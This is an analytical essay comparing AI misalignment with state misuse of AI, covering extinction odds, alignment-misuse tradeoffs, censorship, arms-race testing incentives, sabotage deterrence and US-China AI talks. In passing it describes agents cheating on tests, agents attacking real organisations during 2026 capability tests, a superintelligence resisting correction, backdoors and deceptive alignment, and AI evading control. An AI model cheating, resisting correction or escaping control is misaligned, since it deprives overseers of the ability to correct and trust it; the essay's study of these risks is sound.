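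These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. They are weaker evidence about state misuse, because the immediate harms they covered were mainly bias, misinformation and job losses. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the ways people mistake AI for something human, accepts that the result counts against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals, but leaves open whether such talk affects what institutions fund and regulate.

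*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. That seems about right for public concern, since people can worry about two things at once. Budgets are different, because money a foundation spends on one risk can't also be spent on the other. To show that extinction talk has harmed work on state misuse, critics would need to find grants, staff or parliamentary time that moved from one to the other, and none of these critics does.

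Critics also say that talk of doom flatters the companies that build AI. In *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and says they help the leading laboratories recruit. He himself sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, says she suspects that for some people the warnings are partly a marketing strategy.

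Hiltzik calls this doom-bragging. His example is a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, which reportedly warns that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". He suggests that the warning might advertise the product's power or distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion. But he also offers an innocent explanation, that omitting the danger would have looked odd when the chief executive talks about it in public.

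A company can profit from a true claim, so its motive affects only how far we should trust its word. Coxon gave up his shares to issue his warning, so the cynical explanation fits him poorly. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be a risky strategy for a company that wants less regulation. The suspicion doesn't affect evidence from outside the industry, such as the British government's tests. It also gives no reason to put state misuse first, because the companies' reports on foreign spies serve as advertising too.

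### The size of the worst outcome

The main argument for putting misalignment first is that people should work hardest to prevent the danger that could do the most harm. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everybody or take control for good, while even a terrible act by a state would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

The case for putting the paperclip maximiser first is stronger because extinction is irreversible. After an ordinary disaster, people investigate the cause and change the rules, and somebody would usually be left to do the same after a mistake about state misuse. Nobody could do that after extinction. Swoboda and colleagues cite Bostrom and the philosophers Leonard Dung and Toby Ord for the view that humanity would probably get only one chance to deal with a dangerous superintelligence.

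The best reply to the argument from scale is that state misuse also has an irreversible worst case, a world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Such a dictatorship may be less likely than a lesser tyranny, but a rogue superintelligence is also less likely than a rogue agent that cheats on a test. Both extremes are improbable, and the argument from scale doesn't show which is more likely.

Critics also doubt the route to extinction. Hiltzik quotes Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of the subject, as saying that such forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Breakthrough Journal argues that an AI that could secretly commandeer factories to make the greenhouse gases in RAND's scenario could presumably also make the extra warheads needed for a nuclear extinction. This weakens RAND's reassurance about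 nuclear war, at least against an AI that already controls a lot of industry.

If the two risks were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, scale would be a good reason to devote more safety work to misalignment, because more of its catastrophes would kill everyone. Scale is no reason to favour misalignment if the aim is to prevent the next million deaths.

### Tiny probabilities

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable once extinction enters a calculation, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. In an extreme version of the problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you believe him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has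 the higher expected value.

The problem is smaller if the calculation counts only people alive now. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, which would rank the risk above few others. If extinction would also prevent a million billion future lives, the same chance amounts to a million expected lives lost. An argument that relies on probabilities this small therefore has to count lives in the distant future.

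Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, defends the safety-engineering rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the rate at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, which Price treats as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity.

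Even low estimates of the danger from AI are well above that limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times one in ten million, although it covers most of a century and the aviation figure covers one flight. In a population of eight billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Harford reports forecasts by AI systems, from a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, that put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Even a tenth of those upper limits would be much larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

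A better objection is that nobody knows the probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use past cases, but there are none of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact partly from physics, but there is no comparable theory of superintelligence. That leaves personal judgement, which varies wildly. Véliz contrasts the 0.38% with another group's estimate of a 30.5% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200, and thinks the spread shows that forecasters are "clueless". Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, makes the same point using the older distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they have no cases from which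 to work them out.

The criticism that the odds are unknown works against anyone who multiplies Evan Hubinger's 10% by eight billion and concludes that misalignment must come first. It doesn't support the objection about tiny probabilities, because someone who says the odds are unknown can't also say they are negligible. Price's rule requires only a chance that we can't dismiss. It applies to state misuse as well as misalignment, since a permanent dictatorship or an engineered plague would be bad enough for a small chance to matter.

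The evidence required to justify a policy should depend on how heavy a burden it imposes and who bears it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting the release of open models, which would burden people who may reject the reasoning behind the restriction. They think governments owe those people a better justification than a forecaster's guess. Funding research burdens people much less.

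In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project faced a possible catastrophe of this kind when they asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later. No one can yet do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence. That is a good reason to pay people to work towards such a calculation, but we can't infer from it how many of them should come from work on state misuse.

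### An adversary nobody can punish

Governments can deter and bargain with one another, but it might be impossible to do either with a misaligned superintelligence. The argument is that if people have fewer ways to restrain such a system once it exists, they should put more effort into preventing its creation.

Hegemon expresses doubt that theories of nuclear deterrence carry over to AI, since deterrence depends on the capacity to hurt the other side and works much better on states than on terrorist groups. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check even on technologically powerful states.

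But an AI would have plenty to lose while it depended on people. Swoboda and colleagues discuss an argument by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligence would need humans to supply its electricity and chips, much as humans need plants to supply oxygen. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to stop before building one. Franzen adds that humanity could call on other, friendly AI systems of comparable power.

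Swoboda and colleagues think these checkpoints would be of little use once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets and persuade people to give it whatever else it needed. That follows fairly directly from the definition of superintelligence, but it doesn't follow for the weaker systems that would come first, which might accept a bargain or behave well to avoid being shut down.

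The argument holds for an AI that already has a decisive advantage, but not for the weaker AIs that people will have to manage first. Its conclusion is also too broad, because deterrence doesn't protect a government's own dissidents, who are in much the same position as humanity would be against a superintelligence.

### Starting before the evidence arrives

Research on misalignment may take a long time, and proof that it was needed may come too late to start. People who accept both premises conclude that the work has to start before the danger is obvious. Even Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. They add that governments still have to choose which risks to prepare for, and that governments don't, for example, prepare much for an alien invasion.

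Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued for the opposite policy in July 2025. It recommended that researchers and policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent harms, because there was "plenty of time" to align a superintelligence. Its main reason was that "not a shred of evidence" suggested AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported that AI systems acting as researchers had mitigated every failure they were assigned.

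That study covers a narrow kind of work, so it doesn't show that superintelligence is near. Brookings also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that larger versions of current systems would produce general intelligence, and the researchers may still be right. But the advice to wait depended on a forecast of what AI agents could do, and that forecast was out of date within about a year. A plan that assumes there is plenty of time needs a way to catch up if the forecast is wrong.

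Early research may not apply to later systems. The incidents of 2026 make this less of a worry for mild misalignment, in which agents cut corners, because developers can already observe it. They provide little evidence about whether early research would apply to a system that hides its goals.

Work on state misuse also needs to start early. The protections that Dubber and Lazar recommend for infrastructure have to be in place before an attack, and it is easier to stop an intelligence service from collecting files on dissidents than to make it delete them. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh on how decisions about a technology today can heavily constrain later choices. The need to start early is therefore as good an argument against postponing much of the work on misuse as it is against postponing work on misalignment.

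### Who is already paying

The last argument for putting misalignment first is that it is neglected. States already pay for armies, intelligence services and cyber defence to protect themselves from one another, while far fewer people work on preventing misalignment, so one more researcher should achieve more by working on misalignment.

The LessWrong post about deliberate harm claims the opposite, that investment in AI safety is dramatically weighted towards alignment, but it gives no figures. Both claims could be true, because they cover different spending. The post's claim is about funders who think of themselves as working on AI safety, while the argument for misalignment includes spending by whole government departments.

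The spending that matters is the part that would reduce misuse of AI, and a large defence budget is a poor guide to its size. Most of the budget pays for soldiers and equipment, and some could make the danger worse, for example by funding a cyber weapon that retaliates automatically.

Large fields can also have gaps. Dubber and Lazar say that the two groups best placed to notice the danger from military cyber agents both missed it, because AI safety researchers were thinking about superintelligence and military ethicists were thinking about armed robots.

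Governments will fund general programmes against foreign hackers anyway, so neglect is a fair reason for donors to choose work on misalignment over another such programme. It is a much weaker reason to choose misalignment over a neglected problem within state misuse. A donor who pays for manual controls at a waterworks, or for lawyers to challenge a surveillance system, may be funding work that no defence ministry would.

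## How work on one risk changes the other

Some research on misalignment gives governments better tools for misusing AI, while other work reduces both risks. The allocation example left out these effects because it treated misalignment and state misuse as separate problems.

### An obedient weapon

An AI system that reliably does what its user wants is safer than one with goals of its own, but it is also a better weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume an AGI that pursues goals and is powerful enough to dominate humanity. A misaligned AGI might take control for its own purposes, while the people an aligned AGI obeys could use it to take control for theirs. They suggest that no one deserves to hold that much power.

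Somebody who wants to use AI to become a dictator needs a system that will carry out a long plan as instructed. A misaligned system might abandon the plan halfway through, so progress on alignment removes an obstacle to seizing power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment increases misuse by definition, because much depends on whose wishes the AI follows. If it gave weight to everyone's interests, no group would be left out for its users to exploit. It also matters whether its goals change when people change their minds. A general who seized an AI with fixed, harmless goals could not easily use it for war, but he could if it always adopted its owner's latest aims. But fixed goals would be disastrous if they were bad, because the AI would resist correction, as the paperclip maximiser does.

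They conclude that some influential current techniques probably do make catastrophic misuse more likely, to the extent that they work. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Companies use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including attackers. Harmlessness is meant to counteract this, but users often get round it with cleverly worded prompts, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove it cheaply. Anthropic's researchers, who developed a variant called constitutional AI, admitted that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". The people best placed to misuse these techniques are the designers themselves, or a government that gives them orders.

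Anthropic's cases of state misuse show that alignment can both help and hinder misuse. The Chinese group GTG-1002 had to check Claude's results for fabrications, so training that made Claude more honest would also have made it better at hacking. But safety training is presumably why Claude refused when Iran's security agencies openly asked it to profile people. The tradeoff therefore seems worst for research that only makes agents more dependable. Companies will pay for that research anyway because customers want dependable agents, so a safety researcher who does it probably has little effect on either risk.

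Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches could avoid the tradeoff. One is robustness, or keeping a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Another is AI control, which limits the damage a system can do even if it tries to evade its safeguards. They also want more research on preventing a takeover without giving anyone detailed control over an AI's behaviour, and they consider good governance essential.

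They want alignment research to continue. Work that cut the chance of an AI takeover by six percentage points would still be worth doing even if it raised the chance of an equally bad misuse catastrophe by three.

### Tools for censors

A government can also misuse alignment methods to control what its citizens learn. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position* that the same methods can stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb or from discussing a massacre.

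Most of the examples come from China, where the internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers. Developers also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, and about half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had checked the finished text.

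Censors can remove a subject from a model's training data or give the model hidden instructions to avoid it. Removing the data is expensive, but users then can't get the information out of the model. Hidden instructions cost almost nothing and take effect at once, but users can get round them more easily. Censorship of training data can also affect models built abroad. Researchers have found that Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped much of the text available in it.

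Alignment researchers probably contribute less to today's AI censorship than the argument suggests. Governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models, which China already does. A ban still leaves citizens with domestic models, and somebody has to make those models comply, but keyword filters and hidden instructions need little new research. Alignment researchers would contribute more if they found a way to make refusals impossible to evade.

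That possibility is a problem for robustness, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a good candidate for avoiding the tradeoff. Ball and Hackemann discuss, without endorsing it, the view that jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the software people use to get past internet censorship. A robust model would resist jailbreaks by foreign hackers who wanted help with an attack, but also by citizens who wanted to know what their government had done. Robustness therefore reduces one kind of state misuse but makes another more effective.

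Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they expect misalignment to become more dangerous as AI gains autonomy. They recommend competition between models, so that people have an alternative to a censored one. They also recommend tests that can detect censorship without the developer's cooperation.

### Does it matter who chose the goal?

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that once AI systems are agents, a person misuses one by giving it an order and leaving it to work, and from then on the harm looks much the same whether the person or the AI chose the goal.

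The attack on Hugging Face supports his point, because the company's staff would have had to shut out the intruders the same way if a foreign government had sent them.

Ngo also thinks the technical work overlaps. Looking for deceptive alignment is much like looking for a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted during training that makes a model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. In both cases, researchers are looking for an input that radically changes the model's behaviour.

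Ngo would talk about a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, instead of misuse and misalignment. Outsiders would need to know how big the coalition was, but not who was in charge of it. Restricting open-weight models makes sense if the worry is terrorists with biological weapons, but if the worry is an army, which will have powerful AI anyway, open-weight models may be worth having because they help defenders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are similarly unsure about releasing a model's weights, since this removes many safeguards but also helps independent safety researchers and stops a few companies from holding all the power.

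Ngo's proposed definition suits people who defend networks, but not everyone who has to choose a remedy. The right remedy depends on whether the problem came from a hacker, whom a government can prosecute, or a model, which its developer can retrain. The definition also fits repression poorly. Mali's intelligence service, for example, isn't trying to grab power, because the government it serves already has it.

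It is easier to see why it matters who chose the goal in a version of the paperclip story where the machine is brilliant at industrial work but has no aims or strategy of its own. A ruler supplies both. He decides what to build, when to hide it and when to move against his rivals, and eventually he controls everything. Other people may end up as powerless as they would under a paperclip maximiser. Better alignment with the ruler's wishes would only help him, because the machine already does as he says. A model that refused such work might have stopped him, as might controls on who could use it, or courts and officials strong enough to resist him. One person can direct only a limited number of machines, and his instructions to them leave evidence that investigators might find. The AI needs fewer abilities in this version than in the original, so it could happen sooner.

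A state that releases an attacking agent and then loses control of it, as Dubber and Lazar fear, needs a different remedy. Deterrence doesn't help once the agent is out. The best hope is a limit that engineers built in beforehand, such as an expiry date or a reliable stop command, along with offline backups kept by the victims. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving any AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires. That is hard to apply to a cyber weapon, whose task is to gain access that nobody has granted. Making the weapon safer would probably also make it weaker, which a government preparing for war may not accept.

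Stix and colleagues warn that ordinary malfunctions might cause a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, add another case without misalignment, in which someone deliberately releases an agent with orders to "survive and spread" and the agent does exactly what its user asked. The remedy is to keep such people from getting powerful models that lack safeguards.

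### How a race shortens testing

Fear of what a rival state might do with AI can make misalignment more likely. If a government believes that a country far enough ahead in AI could dominate the others, it sees each month of safety testing as time for its rival to catch up.

Next, officials start to accept a greater risk of losing control of AI because losing to a rival state seems worse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials might tolerate a risk of losing control above 10%. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

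The government may then let AI systems take over AI research to save time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress were only ten times as fast, a decade of development would fit into one year, and a six-month safety test would delay work that now takes five years. They think a country that ran this process at full speed with the best existing safeguards would very probably lose control of it. The rival sees this and cuts its own testing, which makes the first government's decision to hurry seem justified.

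An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard for either side to stop. Suppose two evenly matched states are racing to build a superintelligence. The winner has a 4% chance of losing control of it if it has tested the system properly and a 10% chance if it has not. When both states test, or both skip testing, each has an even chance of winning. When only one skips, that state wins 65% of the time. Loss of control does 100 units of harm to each state, whichever state caused it. If the winner keeps control, the loser suffers 50 units. The table shows one state's expected harm.

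| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| This state tests | 28.0 | 37.2 |
| This state skips testing | 24.7 | 32.5 |

A state lowers its own expected loss by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. But if both skip them, each has an expected loss of 32.5, compared with 28 if both run them. Neither becomes more likely to win, and the chance of losing control rises from 4% to 10%.

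The result changes if officials count the rival's victory as a loss of only 10 units. Testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, with a loss of 8.8 rather than 11.3 if the rival tests, and 13.8 rather than 14.5 if it doesn't. Exaggerating what a rival would do with superintelligence therefore makes misalignment more likely, while convincing officials that they could lose control of their own system makes it less likely. A story like the paperclip maximiser can help convince them.

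But fear of extinction can also be an argument for hurrying. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) say AI companies and safety organisations have used a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify adopting AI quickly for military use. In their view, this lets technologists decide how much danger the public should accept. They also warn that adversaries could exploit flaws in hastily adopted AI, so the rush could make the country less secure.

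Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the early nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks people accept. He thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure a risk and leave society to decide whether to take it. American regulators and elected representatives set safety standards for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not have to destroy standards.

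Khlaaf and Myers West are right that the people who profit from a system should not set its safety threshold alone, even though a superintelligence would be much harder to assess than a reactor. Competition has not removed all restraint. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors were releasing new models.

### Slowing down or threatening sabotage

The obvious way out of a race is for everyone to slow down, and some campaigners have called for a pause in AI development. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that stopping or slowing especially dangerous kinds of development could reduce both risks, because it would give regulators and the rest of society more time to adapt.

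Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary pause unrealistic. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking and acting autonomously. Without a way to check compliance, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. Under this arrangement, called mutual assured AI malfunction, a country that tried to gain a monopoly on advanced AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would have a reason to act whether they expected the country to control the AI or to lose control of it. They might begin by spying, then secretly damage training runs, then openly attack data centres over the internet, and use missiles only after that, if at all.

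Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Builders can't currently protect data centres above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building them deep underground might take three to five times as long. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states agree on what each step would mean, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs ordinary AI services.

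One serious weakness of the plan is that a state has to know when a rival's project has become dangerous, which is much the same problem as checking whether a rival has really paused. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, but the same threat would also give them a reason to hide their work.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their plan requires each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, yet they recommend cyberattacks that are hard to distinguish from ordinary training failures. If a government mistakes sabotage for a software bug, it won't learn that its rival is ready to attack. It might also mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate. An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centre could also start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

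Sabotage could even cause misalignment. Someone who corrupts a model's training data wants the model to fail, but might instead produce a capable model with damaged safeguards. To prepare for such attacks, both governments would build better hacking tools, which they could use for other kinds of state misuse. The threat of sabotage, like other forms of deterrence, would not protect dissidents.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue plausibly that a bid for monopoly would provoke an attack. But their plan works safely only with good inspections, which would also remove one of their two main objections to an agreed pause.

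### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to talk about both risks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a dialogue on AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. The American concern then was misuse by people outside government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

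Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that at a September summit in Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November. The agenda had grown by then, and Bessent said future talks could cover both uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only the kind of machine in the paperclip story.

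In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an agent that breaks into websites in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. The victim may not know at first which it is facing, so a quick explanation could prevent retaliation for an accident. But a government that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to claim that its agent had escaped.

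By November, Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could ease the race if each side believed the other really was testing its models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). If both armed forces kept to that, it would directly limit state misuse. But the word "major" leaves room for autonomous drones or cyber agents in smaller operations.

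EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI on the same day that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The United States had just tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China was threatening countermeasures. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

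These talks are more likely to help prevent loss of control and terrorism, which both governments fear, than most misuse by states. Neither government has publicly offered to stop using AI to spy on the other, and talks between governments are unlikely to protect people from their own government.

### Work that serves both aims

Some safety measures reduce both risks, though each has gaps.

| Measure | Against misalignment | Against state misuse | Main gap |
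|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers | Makes it harder for a government to steal a model and remove its safeguards | Governments can train their own models or download open-weight ones |
| Monitoring use | Can reveal an agent that goes beyond its task | Can reveal spies, weapons builders and secret police | The developer can't see models that a government runs itself |
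| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Shows what a rogue agent could do | Shows how much a hostile government could gain from the model | Doesn't show what the model or the government will choose to do |
| Incident reporting | Helps other developers find the same fault | Warns victims and other companies about an operation | Governments rarely report their own misuse |

Protecting the weights matters because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, a thief who has them is in the same position as the model's designer. It is also difficult, since even US intelligence agencies such as the NSA and the CIA have had severe security breaches. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. They want companies to keep weights away from terrorists, but their plan for deterrence by sabotage requires that rival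 states can still get in.

Monitoring only helps if somebody recognises the importance of what it finds, which OpenAI did not do in time with the agents' message board. Monitoring also creates records of what people ask an AI, and a repressive government could demand these records from the company. Developers can reduce this danger by deleting records they no longer need for an investigation.

Capability tests can themselves cause harm, as they did when agents attacked real organisations in 2026, so testers need secure networks and people monitoring the tests as they run. Publishing the results helps defenders prepare, but armed forces can also use them to see which models are worth acquiring.

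The law is starting to require reporting. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical incidents developers must report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce. To address state misuse too, reporting rules would have to cover deliberate attacks and let companies report a government's misuse to someone other than that government.

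Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect other measures to reduce both risks, including independent risk assessments before release, clearer legal liability for harm, and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. They think governance is less likely than technical alignment work to raise one risk while lowering the other. But identity checks do little to restrain a government with its own data centres.

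Other work helps with only one risk. Training that doesn't reward agents for cheating reduces misalignment, but it doesn't stop a government from giving a well-behaved agent a harmful order. Sanctions on a surveillance contractor, or a court ruling that police need a warrant to search phone records, can restrain a government, but they don't correct a model that has learned the wrong goal. When funders divide money among projects like these, they have to trade one risk off against the other.
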